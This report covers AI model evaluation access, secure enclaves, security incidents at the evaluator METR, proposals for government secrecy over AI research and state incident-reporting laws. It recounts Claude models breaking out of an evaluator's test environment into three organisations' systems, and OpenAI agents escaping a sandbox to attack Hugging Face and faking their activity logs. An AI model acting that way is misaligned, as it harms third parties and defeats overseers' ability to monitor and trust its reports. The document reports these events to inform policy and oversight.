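Training data and internal documents help evaluators interpret what they see. For example, GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in a computer language for diagrams. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that this is less impressive if the model's training data contained many similar drawings. Internal test results and incident reports can show evaluators where to look for problems.

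Rivals could copy the way a company selects its data, and attackers could exploit a list of known weaknesses. Bucknall and colleagues note that companies can also have a motive other than security, because hiding the data can help them defend themselves against copyright claims.

Charnock and colleagues combined these grades into three access levels. The lowest lets evaluators query the model and gives them basic information about it, the middle one adds fine-tuning and token probabilities, and the highest gives white-box access and full internal reports. As far as they knew, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a model whose weights were not public.

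### Levels of assurance

An investor or regulator cannot judge from a list of permissions how far to trust the result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be about a company. They stressed that their cost estimates were very uncertain.

| Level | Length of audit | Some of what the auditor can use | Estimated cost | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
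|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, written reasoning, filters on or off | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, some training data, past incidents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
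| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Weights, training data and hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

An auditor at the lowest level takes much of what the company says on trust and would probably miss deliberate concealment. An auditor at the highest level should catch even small hidden training runs, and Brundage and colleagues thought governments might need audits at that level to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. For the time being, they recommended AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 for the most advanced.

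Very few audits had reached even the lowest level. One that had was a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage.

### Research interfaces and work on company machines

In 2023, Bucknall and Trager proposed that companies run a research interface alongside their commercial one. An evaluator would send a request, and the company's servers would carry it out and return only the permitted result. The evaluator could fine-tune a model or read its token probabilities without holding the weights. Companies would keep old versions available so that others could repeat an experiment, and would reserve the most sensitive functions for the researchers they trusted most. Bucknall and Trager admitted that deciding fairly who deserved that trust would be difficult.

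Some evaluators need to run their own programs. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has suggested giving them a mock version of the model or data. The evaluator writes a program and tests it on the mock version, and the company then runs it on the real one. In one such design, the company has to read and approve all the code first, which protects its secrets but slows down exploratory work.

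Evaluators can do open-ended work on site at the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the "clean rooms" that companies use in merger negotiations, where a separate team examines confidential material on isolated systems. The company can give each visitor a temporary account, limit it to the necessary files and record which ones the visitor opens.

An AI developer can also divide the audit so that no single outsider sees everything. The drawback, as with compartmentalization elsewhere, is that one auditor may see odd training data and another may see odd behaviour, but neither can connect the two.

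All this takes company staff time, and Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may have few people who know how to set it up. They suggest that a company appoint one person to deal with the evaluators, as is common in other industries.

### Keeping the test secret from the developer

Research interfaces and company machines protect the developer's secrets, but they let whoever runs the servers record the evaluator's test questions. If those questions end up in the training data, the model may do well on the test without being any safer. Tests of a model's knowledge of weapons may also contain information that is itself dangerous.

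Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to hide. P_D and P_E are the sets of information that the developer and the evaluator want to hide, and R_D and R_E are the sets that each needs. The problem exists when P_D ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_D are both non-empty. For example, the evaluator needs activations that the developer wants to hide. The developer wants proof that nobody is misusing a helpful-only model, and the obvious proof is a record of the evaluator's questions, which the evaluator wants to hide.

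Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars recognised the official emissions test and cut their pollution only during the test. An AI company would not need software to recognise a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place. It could also give evaluators one version of a model and release another. Giving each version a fixed identification number would help evaluators check for this, and the number need not reveal anything about the model.

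ARC-AGI's creators tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of their reasoning questions instead of the fully private set, because the questions had to pass through the company's servers, where they could leak. Some companies offer not to store queries, but customers have no obvious way to check that they keep this promise.

One argument for letting the developer watch the test is that it can then help the evaluators. After an early audit by the organisation now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a company can offer much of this help without seeing the test, by telling evaluators more about the model.

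### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that even the machine's operator cannot read. It can hide the model from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer. The two sides first agree on the program that will run the test. The chip loads the program and signs a digital fingerprint of it, which each side checks. The developer then sends the enclave the key for its encrypted model, and the evaluator sends the key for its encrypted questions. The chip decrypts both inside the enclave, runs the test and releases only what the two sides agreed on, such as a score.

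OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the group's 2024 pilot with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute. The pilot used Nvidia H100 chips. It put neither side's real secrets at risk, because GPT-2, an openly available model that OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and AISI supplied questions from a public biology dataset.

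The pilot showed that the parts could work together, but it had serious limits. It could run only a fixed set of questions, and the evaluator could see the model's architecture, though not its weights. Everyone had to be online at the same time. According to Brundage and colleagues, the partners had still used the method only on small systems as of January 2026.

OpenMined reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that two organisations have since used its software with a real commercial model. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and intends to use the results in voluntary standards.

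An enclave works well for a test with fixed questions and a final score. It is harder to use for more creative testing, where an evaluator reads an answer and thinks of a better question. If the enclave sent the answers only to the evaluator, the developer could not see whether the evaluator was using a model without safeguards to collect instructions for a weapon. The two sides could agree on an automatic filter inside the enclave, but it might block the answers the evaluator needed to read.

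One alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a developer prove that a score came from a particular model without revealing the weights. Existing versions assume that the developer can see the test, and they are still too slow for routine use on large models. A simpler option is a neutral go-between that sees everything and tells the developer and the evaluator only what each needs to know. Companies would have to give up some control, and the go-between would hold both sides' secrets.

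### The evaluator as a target

An evaluator with deep access is an attractive target for theft, and one that works for several companies may hold secrets from all of them. Its staff could also unintentionally carry ideas from one company to another.

In February 2026 METR described how it tries to prevent leaks. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. When a company lends METR an unreleased model, METR gives the model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the people evaluating it can see what it writes. They work on a private copy of METR's software. New employees practise answering awkward questions from someone playing an outsider.

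The policy warns staff about less obvious leaks, such as a meeting title on the screen outside a conference room or a bet on a public prediction market. Even saying that METR does not have access to a model can leak information, because people will notice when METR declines to say the same about another model.

METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses and reviews them. It praises staff who handle secrets carefully and encourages everyone to flag possible lapses. Under such a system, a laboratory technician who keeps quiet about a mislaid vial for fear of losing her job might report it instead.

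But the rules restrict what METR's staff can tell the public. They may not use private information to comment on a company, and the policy advises against sweeping judgements even when public evidence supports them. A researcher who has seen an alarming model has to rely on METR's official reports to warn the public. Because of the codenames and private copies, fewer colleagues can check an evaluation for mistakes, although METR shares its general methods more widely among its staff.

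### Two incidents at METR

On 31 August, METR (2026) described two security incidents that had happened within a few months despite these precautions. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. The researcher had used AI to write the web application, and a flaw in it silently turned the login off. An attacker found the page and asked an agent for its API key, the code that gave it access to AI models, and the agent provided it.

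The attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits, which the models' developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its normal work involves enormous numbers of queries and many strange error messages. There was also no way to put a spending limit on the key.

The stolen key worked only on models that were already public, because METR had given the researcher no sensitive access. The damage would have been worse if the researcher had been working on an unreleased model. The confidentiality levels limited what the attacker could reach, even though METR's other controls had failed to keep the key off a personal server.

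The levels worked less well in May. Somebody warned METR that hackers, apparently after money, were targeting it and might be looking for access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search for weak points and tried to trick staff into revealing their passwords. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool for searching one of its databases. The database was supposed to contain results only from non-sensitive models, but somebody had included some from sensitive models by mistake.

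The hackers briefly probed the tool, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw. METR took the tool offline during its first response to the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent researcher later reported it, and METR paid a reward.

METR treated both incidents as near misses. It hired a head of security, separated its public websites from its internal systems and tightened its rules on personal servers. During the May attack, it cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated, which shows that poor security can interrupt safety work too.

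METR published the details, which let other evaluators check for the same faults. Before publishing, it showed the post to some of the companies it works with and made what it called minor changes to the wording.

Giving outside evaluators access carries risks besides leaks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet from an outside evaluator's test environment, or while interacting with it, and broke into the systems of three organisations. Irregular, a firm that runs such tests, promises in *Addressing Recent Incidents* a paper on how to conduct them securely. METR found no evidence of similar break-ins in an initial check of its own evaluations.

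### How much security scrutiny costs

Charnock and colleagues think that, with suitable safeguards, companies could already offer fine-tuning, token probabilities and more information about their models without much risk. This view has some support, since evaluators can do a great deal on a company's own servers without being able to copy the weights.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also given AISI and its American counterpart several versions of their safeguards and details of known weaknesses. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes this work as voluntary and ongoing, so both companies presumably find it worth the risk.

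The evidence is still limited. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) found little data on the risks and benefits of different kinds of access. The incidents at METR involved a single evaluator and, as far as METR knows, no loss of sensitive information. But the risk grows with the number of evaluators, as it does with the number of employees who have access. Keeping the weights and most of the data on the company's machines would make a leak less harmful.

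If these methods really weaken security only slightly, companies are making surprisingly little use of them. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators still had only query access, although by autumn 2026 a few were working inside the companies with much more access. Security can explain some of this limited use, since enclaves are immature and white-box access is risky without them.

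The risk of leaks does not explain why evaluators get so little time. Apollo Research and AISI had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. An evaluator who sends queries through the same interface for four weeks instead of one learns few extra secrets, but the longer test may delay the company's release.

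Companies have mostly been free to make that choice because evaluations have generally been voluntary. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer who dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline the evaluation.

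## Proposals to put AI research under state secrecy, 2024 to 2026

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how well to guard their models and which outside evaluators get access. Since 2024, some writers and officials have argued that the most advanced work is too important to leave these decisions to companies, and that the US government should secure the work or take it over. Their proposals would bring security clearances and closed sites to a field that published much of its research until a few years ago.

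### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known proposal in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at all mental tasks. Superintelligence, or AI much smarter than any person, would come after that. He expected a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure location, work in rooms built for classified material, and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

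Aschenbrenner did not think the project required outright nationalisation. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the government, which might deal with them much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing. He called his main claim a prediction, but he also thought the project was the only sane option, and compared leaving the work to private companies to developing atomic bombs by "letting Uber just improvise".

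His main argument was about spies. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another essay in the series, he complained that AI companies compared their security with that of other start-ups and could barely keep out amateur hackers, let alone China's Ministry of State Security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and asserts that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. That claim is hard to check, but the general worry is reasonable. RAND also thought that stopping the most capable states would probably take help from national security agencies. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun recruiting from the intelligence agencies, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026).

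Aschenbrenner also argued that good security would give developers more time for safety work. For example, if a test suggests that an American project's newest model is deceiving people, a project 12 months ahead of its nearest rival could stop training for three months to investigate and still be nine months ahead. If the rival had been copying the weights all along, the lead would be close to zero and the same pause would put the project behind. The project's own precautions would also do little to protect people, because everyone's safety would depend on how careful the rival was.

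A lead helps safety only if the people in charge are willing to use it to slow down, and the Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. By the end of 1944 its leaders had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but they did not slow down. Aschenbrenner was not confident that a government project would make such decisions well, but he thought start-ups would do worse.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave the idea some official standing. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that the money would go to leading AI companies through long-term contracts. The commission seems to have been thinking more of the wartime project's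 budget and speed than of its secrecy.

### Official steps in 2025 and 2026

Officials have so far used the Manhattan Project's name more than its methods. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). But officials cannot simply classify a company's private research, because the 2009 executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that somebody produces for it. To classify private AI research, the government would need a contract with the company or a new law like the Atomic Energy Act, under which nuclear data can be secret from the moment it is created.

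In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The agreements made some uses of the models secret, but not the companies' research.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told several agencies to create a classified way to measure how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, but the law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*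 (2026) that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary steps.

Three days later the president signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which comes closest to the security help that Aschenbrenner wanted. It directs military and intelligence agencies to offer willing companies threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, and better protection for data centres. It also calls for high-security computing facilities and a classified annex.

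One clause in the memorandum could make an unsafe model harder to fix. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is meant to stop a supplier, or a spy inside one, from switching off a system during a war. But a developer that found a dangerous fault in its model would have to persuade officials, who might know much less about the fault than the developer, before it could correct the copy on a classified network.

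The most forceful step came on 12 June, when the government used export law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that the government had never before used export controls to keep foreigners from a frontier model, and that Anthropic had already given the government an early look at the technology and worked with it to reduce the risks. On 26 June the commerce secretary exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

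By August the voluntary framework was finished, but the White House would not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was not classified, but only a few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were known to have reviewed a draft. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that members of Congress called the administration's approach "ad-hoc". A coalition from the left and right asked for the framework to be published, and open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

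There is a fair case for classifying the tests, because a published set of hacking problems could end up in a model's training data and an adversary might learn from the thresholds what American agencies consider a serious weapon. The European Union nevertheless publishes its criteria for sorting AI by risk, a contrast Cooley draws in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). The case for withholding the framework is much weaker. To classify it, officials would have had to be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do, a requirement they avoided by leaving it unclassified and unpublished.

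In October the president put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The task force has 120 days to report, until early 2027. It first commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of AI models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

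### What critics fear

Secrecy makes it harder for scientists to object to a project in public. An article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, recalled that the Manhattan Project used secrecy to suppress scientists' dissent. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues petitioned President Truman over the use of the bomb on Japan. The Army classified the petition, and Truman probably never saw it. If managers of a classified AI project ignored a safety researcher's warning, she could be silenced too, because telling a journalist or an outside colleague might be a crime.

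Government testers may also become less useful to outsiders. The Commerce Department's small centre for testing AI models, the American counterpart of Britain's AISI, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Neither change proves that the centre has hidden a dangerous result, but other developers can no longer learn from its work, and outsiders cannot tell whether politics has affected it.

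Excluding foreign-born researchers could do more damage in AI than it did in work on select agents. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked where AI researchers come from, studied researchers with papers at a leading conference in 2022. Among the top researchers at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those who studied in China will have become US citizens since, so the 38% figure overstates how many people a citizenship rule would exclude. Even so, few AI companies could lose a large part of that group without losing safety researchers too.

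The Manhattan Project did not ban foreigners. A ban would have kept out Klaus Fuchs, the German-born Soviet spy, but also Emilio Segrè, the refugee from Fascist Italy who spotted the danger at Oak Ridge. It would not have kept out Theodore Hall, who was born in New York and also gave the Soviet Union secrets from Los Alamos. Such bans can come abruptly. In June 2026, Anthropic's foreign employees were barred for two weeks from a model that their company was responsible for making safe, although there is no public evidence that this disrupted any safety test.

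Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a rival country would see an American bid for superintelligence as a threat to its survival. The rival could sabotage the training with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb the data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Secrecy about the research would not conceal the project's existence, because a huge data centre is difficult to hide. Rivals would have to guess at the project's purpose and might well assume the worst. *Superintelligence Strategy* does recommend strong protection for model weights, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors.

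*Against Aschenbrenner* makes the related objection that describing AI as a contest between nations helps cause the dangerous race Aschenbrenner claims only to predict. Aschenbrenner could answer that China will compete regardless of how Americans write about AI. Both could be partly right, since how hard a country competes may depend on what it thinks its rival is doing.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought considered merging all Western efforts to build AGI. A merger would end the race between Western companies but might intensify the race with China. A single project could have better security, though it would also be a more tempting target. Forethought found the overall balance very unclear but leaned against a merger, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. It also thought governments could improve security at several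 companies without merging them.

*An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* suggests that the state could leave the underlying models in private hands and classify only its own sensitive uses of them. Most researchers would then not need security clearances. However, this would not help if a foreign government wants to steal the model itself.

State control of AI does not require secrecy. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants public ownership because he does not trust billionaires with such a dangerous technology. A publicly owned developer could publish more about its accidents than a private one, although the AEC's record with its own plants gives reason to doubt that it would.

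### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Somebody who learned how an atomic bomb worked in 1945 still needed an industrial plant to make the uranium or plutonium. An AI model's weights are both the secret and the finished product, which strengthens the case for guarding them. But it should also make security less harmful to safety, because a company can lock up the weights and still let people discuss what went wrong with the model. That was harder at Hanford, where even contamination figures gave clues to plutonium output. The main exception for AI is a report that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards, which a stranger could use the same day. Because weights can be copied, a hundred cleared testers could also examine the same model at once in a guarded building.

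Competition makes secrecy more harmful to safety. The American government owned all its nuclear weapons plants, so in principle one well-informed official could have warned them all about a hazard. Several competing companies now train similar AI models by similar methods, so the models probably share some faults. If each company kept its safety findings secret under its own government contract, the companies could not pool their warnings. Secrecy would also protect a technique for less time, because a competitor may reinvent it within months. A merger would let the researchers share warnings, but no rival company would be left to check their claims.

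Customers provide another check that nuclear weapons never had. Gibbons cites two experts who argue that releasing a powerful AI model to the public has no nuclear equivalent. Release is dangerous because criminals get the model too, but it also lets millions of users find its faults. A state project that kept its best models to itself would have to rely on its own staff and reviewers to find those faults.

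The most important difference between nuclear weapons work and AI development is in scientific understanding. The physicists at Los Alamos already understood the hazard at Oak Ridge and only had to pass on what they knew. When nuclear scientists made serious mistakes, they had a theory they could use to find the error. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a large AI model behaves as it does. This makes it even harder to judge who needs to know about a newly found fault, so secrecy about research on faults harms safety more than it did at Oak Ridge. This lack of understanding is also a good reason to limit who can run the most powerful models.

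### What cleared reviewers could still see

A classified project could keep its network defences, guard rotas and most of its training methods from reviewers without much harm to safety. Reviewers would need the results of tests for dangerous behaviour, the incident reports, the gaps in monitoring, and the argument that the next model is safe to train. They would also need to question the model on the project's own machines, talk to staff without a manager in the room, and occasionally see some training data.

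*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block major decisions, such as training a new model or giving an existing model more access to other systems. Before each new stage, the project would have to make a positive case that going ahead was safe. Senior leaders and technical staff could each trigger an emergency pause. The plan also includes specialised auditors, a separate team to monitor risks, formal ways to dissent and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

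Such a board would have much more power than the one that oversees nuclear weapons sites, which can only advise and has been short of members since 2025. If the law required a board's consent, empty seats would at least be a reason to stop. That would pressure the president to fill them, though in a race with China he might find it easier to ask Congress to waive the requirement.

Aschenbrenner also saw a need for some outside control. He wrote that Congress and even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project, and suggested that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials. (A few senior members of Congress did learn of the bomb during the war, because the Army needed their help to hide its budget.) Senators could reject an unsuitable director, but they would need technical advice to judge the director's later claims about safety.

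The reviewers should also be independent of the project. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes a dispute over the NSA's role in testing, in which OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should evaluate models. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which wants to use the most capable models quickly, so the NSA has some of the conflict of interest that the AEC had. Horizon suggests the nuclear weapons laboratories as possible hosts for classified evaluations. They have secure buildings and experienced scientists, but the Energy Department, which owns them, is promoting its own AI programme.

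The June memorandum also asked officials to begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government. Horizon describes it as a vetted pool that agencies can call on. This could shorten the wait for qualified reviewers, who might otherwise spend months getting a clearance after a problem appeared. But the agencies would decide when to call them, so the experts could not start an investigation on their own.

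## Confidential incident reports in AI laws, 2025 and 2026

As long as private companies do most advanced AI research, governments largely depend on them to report accidents. California and the European Union now require some reports, and New York will from January 2027. All three keep the reports confidential. An official may therefore learn of an accident while other companies that run similar models do not.

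California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first law of its kind in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large frontier developers and have extra duties.

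### What SB 53 requires

Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents". According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the term covers four kinds of event:

- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
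- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition applies only if the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. Deception is therefore the only incident that a developer must report before anyone has been hurt or a vast amount of property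 has been lost.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

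Members of the public can also report incidents through Cal OES's online portal, which the agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes as confidential. Cal OES must review the developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

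Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, and only officials with a "specific need to know" may read them. Employees who manage the risk of critical incidents can report dangers and violations to the state attorney general, and the law forbids the company to retaliate.

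SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and the protected employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, the state's counterpart to the federal Freedom of Information Act. The legislature said that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold some details, but the exemption covers the whole document and has no time limit. As with the federal clause on releases of select agents, officials do not have to find that disclosure would do harm.

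SB 53's secrecy rules are more selective for the safety documents that developers must publish. A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of information it removed and the reason, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The legislature could have required Cal OES to publish incident reports on similar terms.

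Cal OES and the attorney general may send incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The clause does not mention the internal-use summaries, so it gives officials no express power to share them. It also does not list other developers as recipients. The law does not expressly forbid Cal OES from writing its own anonymous warning and sending it to other developers, but it does not require this.

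From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the governor and the legislature an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for employee reports. Both reports must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. CalMatters pointed out that the public will not learn which models were involved. An incident that Cal OES reviews just after finishing one report may not appear until the next, almost a year later.

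### How the bill became narrower

SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, undergo annual audits and be able to shut their models down, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), they recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users.

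Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, five months before the experts reported, and lawmakers later added some of the experts' recommendations to it. The drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that the version before the final amendments would have had developers send incident reports to the attorney general. That version already exempted the reports from public records requests, so their secrecy was not a last-minute concession to the companies.

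In an analysis dated 11 September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the late amendments made to satisfy the bill's opponents. Lawmakers had limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and had replaced public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments with confidential summaries. They had also dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

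The committee did not cite a security problem as the reason for making the summaries confidential. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill had become weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. Security may still be a good reason for the change, because a summary of internal risks could well contain information useful to a spy. But lawmakers could have protected that information with the same redaction rules they applied to published frameworks.

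The compromise produced a law. Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard with Newsom on a meaningful bill that the governor would sign.

### The law's first test

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Cal OES official Jonathan Snow said that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The Mission Local article *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) adds that the law did not cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

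Nobody was injured, so the only clause that might have applied was the one on deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through its conditions and found each of them uncertain:

- It was not yet publicly known whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that they had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, which makes deception more plausible.
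- The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, but OpenAI had not designed it to make them deceive the company or attack a real target.
- It was hard to show that an incident with limited financial damage demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion for tests more broadly and concludes that it covered OpenAI's evaluation. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the wording, because the law excludes only tests designed to bring out the behaviour in question. They also point out that a developer often cannot tell whether an incident shows deception or increased risk until someone has investigated it, yet the report is supposed to give officials the information they need to investigate.

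The public learned of the attack anyway, because Hugging Face detected it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its own part five days later. If the agents had attacked a company with worse monitoring, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI to disclose the attack.

By early December 2026, no incident report filed under SB 53 was publicly known. Companies may have had no qualifying incidents, filed reports that the public did not hear about, or wrongly decided that they did not have to file. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that analysed the bill, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

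### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought it closer to California's SB 53, and the two laws now have the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Illinois has passed a similar law, and Arnold and Llerena write that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. A theft of model weights that injures nobody is therefore not reportable in any of them.

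The New York law sets a shorter deadline. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. The developer cannot postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate. Fines for large developers can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

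The reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office may send other government bodies both incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks, and the copies remain exempt from public requests, according to the text of the act published by the New York State Senate. New York thus avoids the gap in California's clause on sharing. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says the act expands access to incident reports, but the wider access is for government.

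The office can also write rules that require more information after an incident. Its first annual report is due in January 2028. The report must include anonymised incident data and anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office could choose to include practical lessons for other developers.

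### Serious incidents in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

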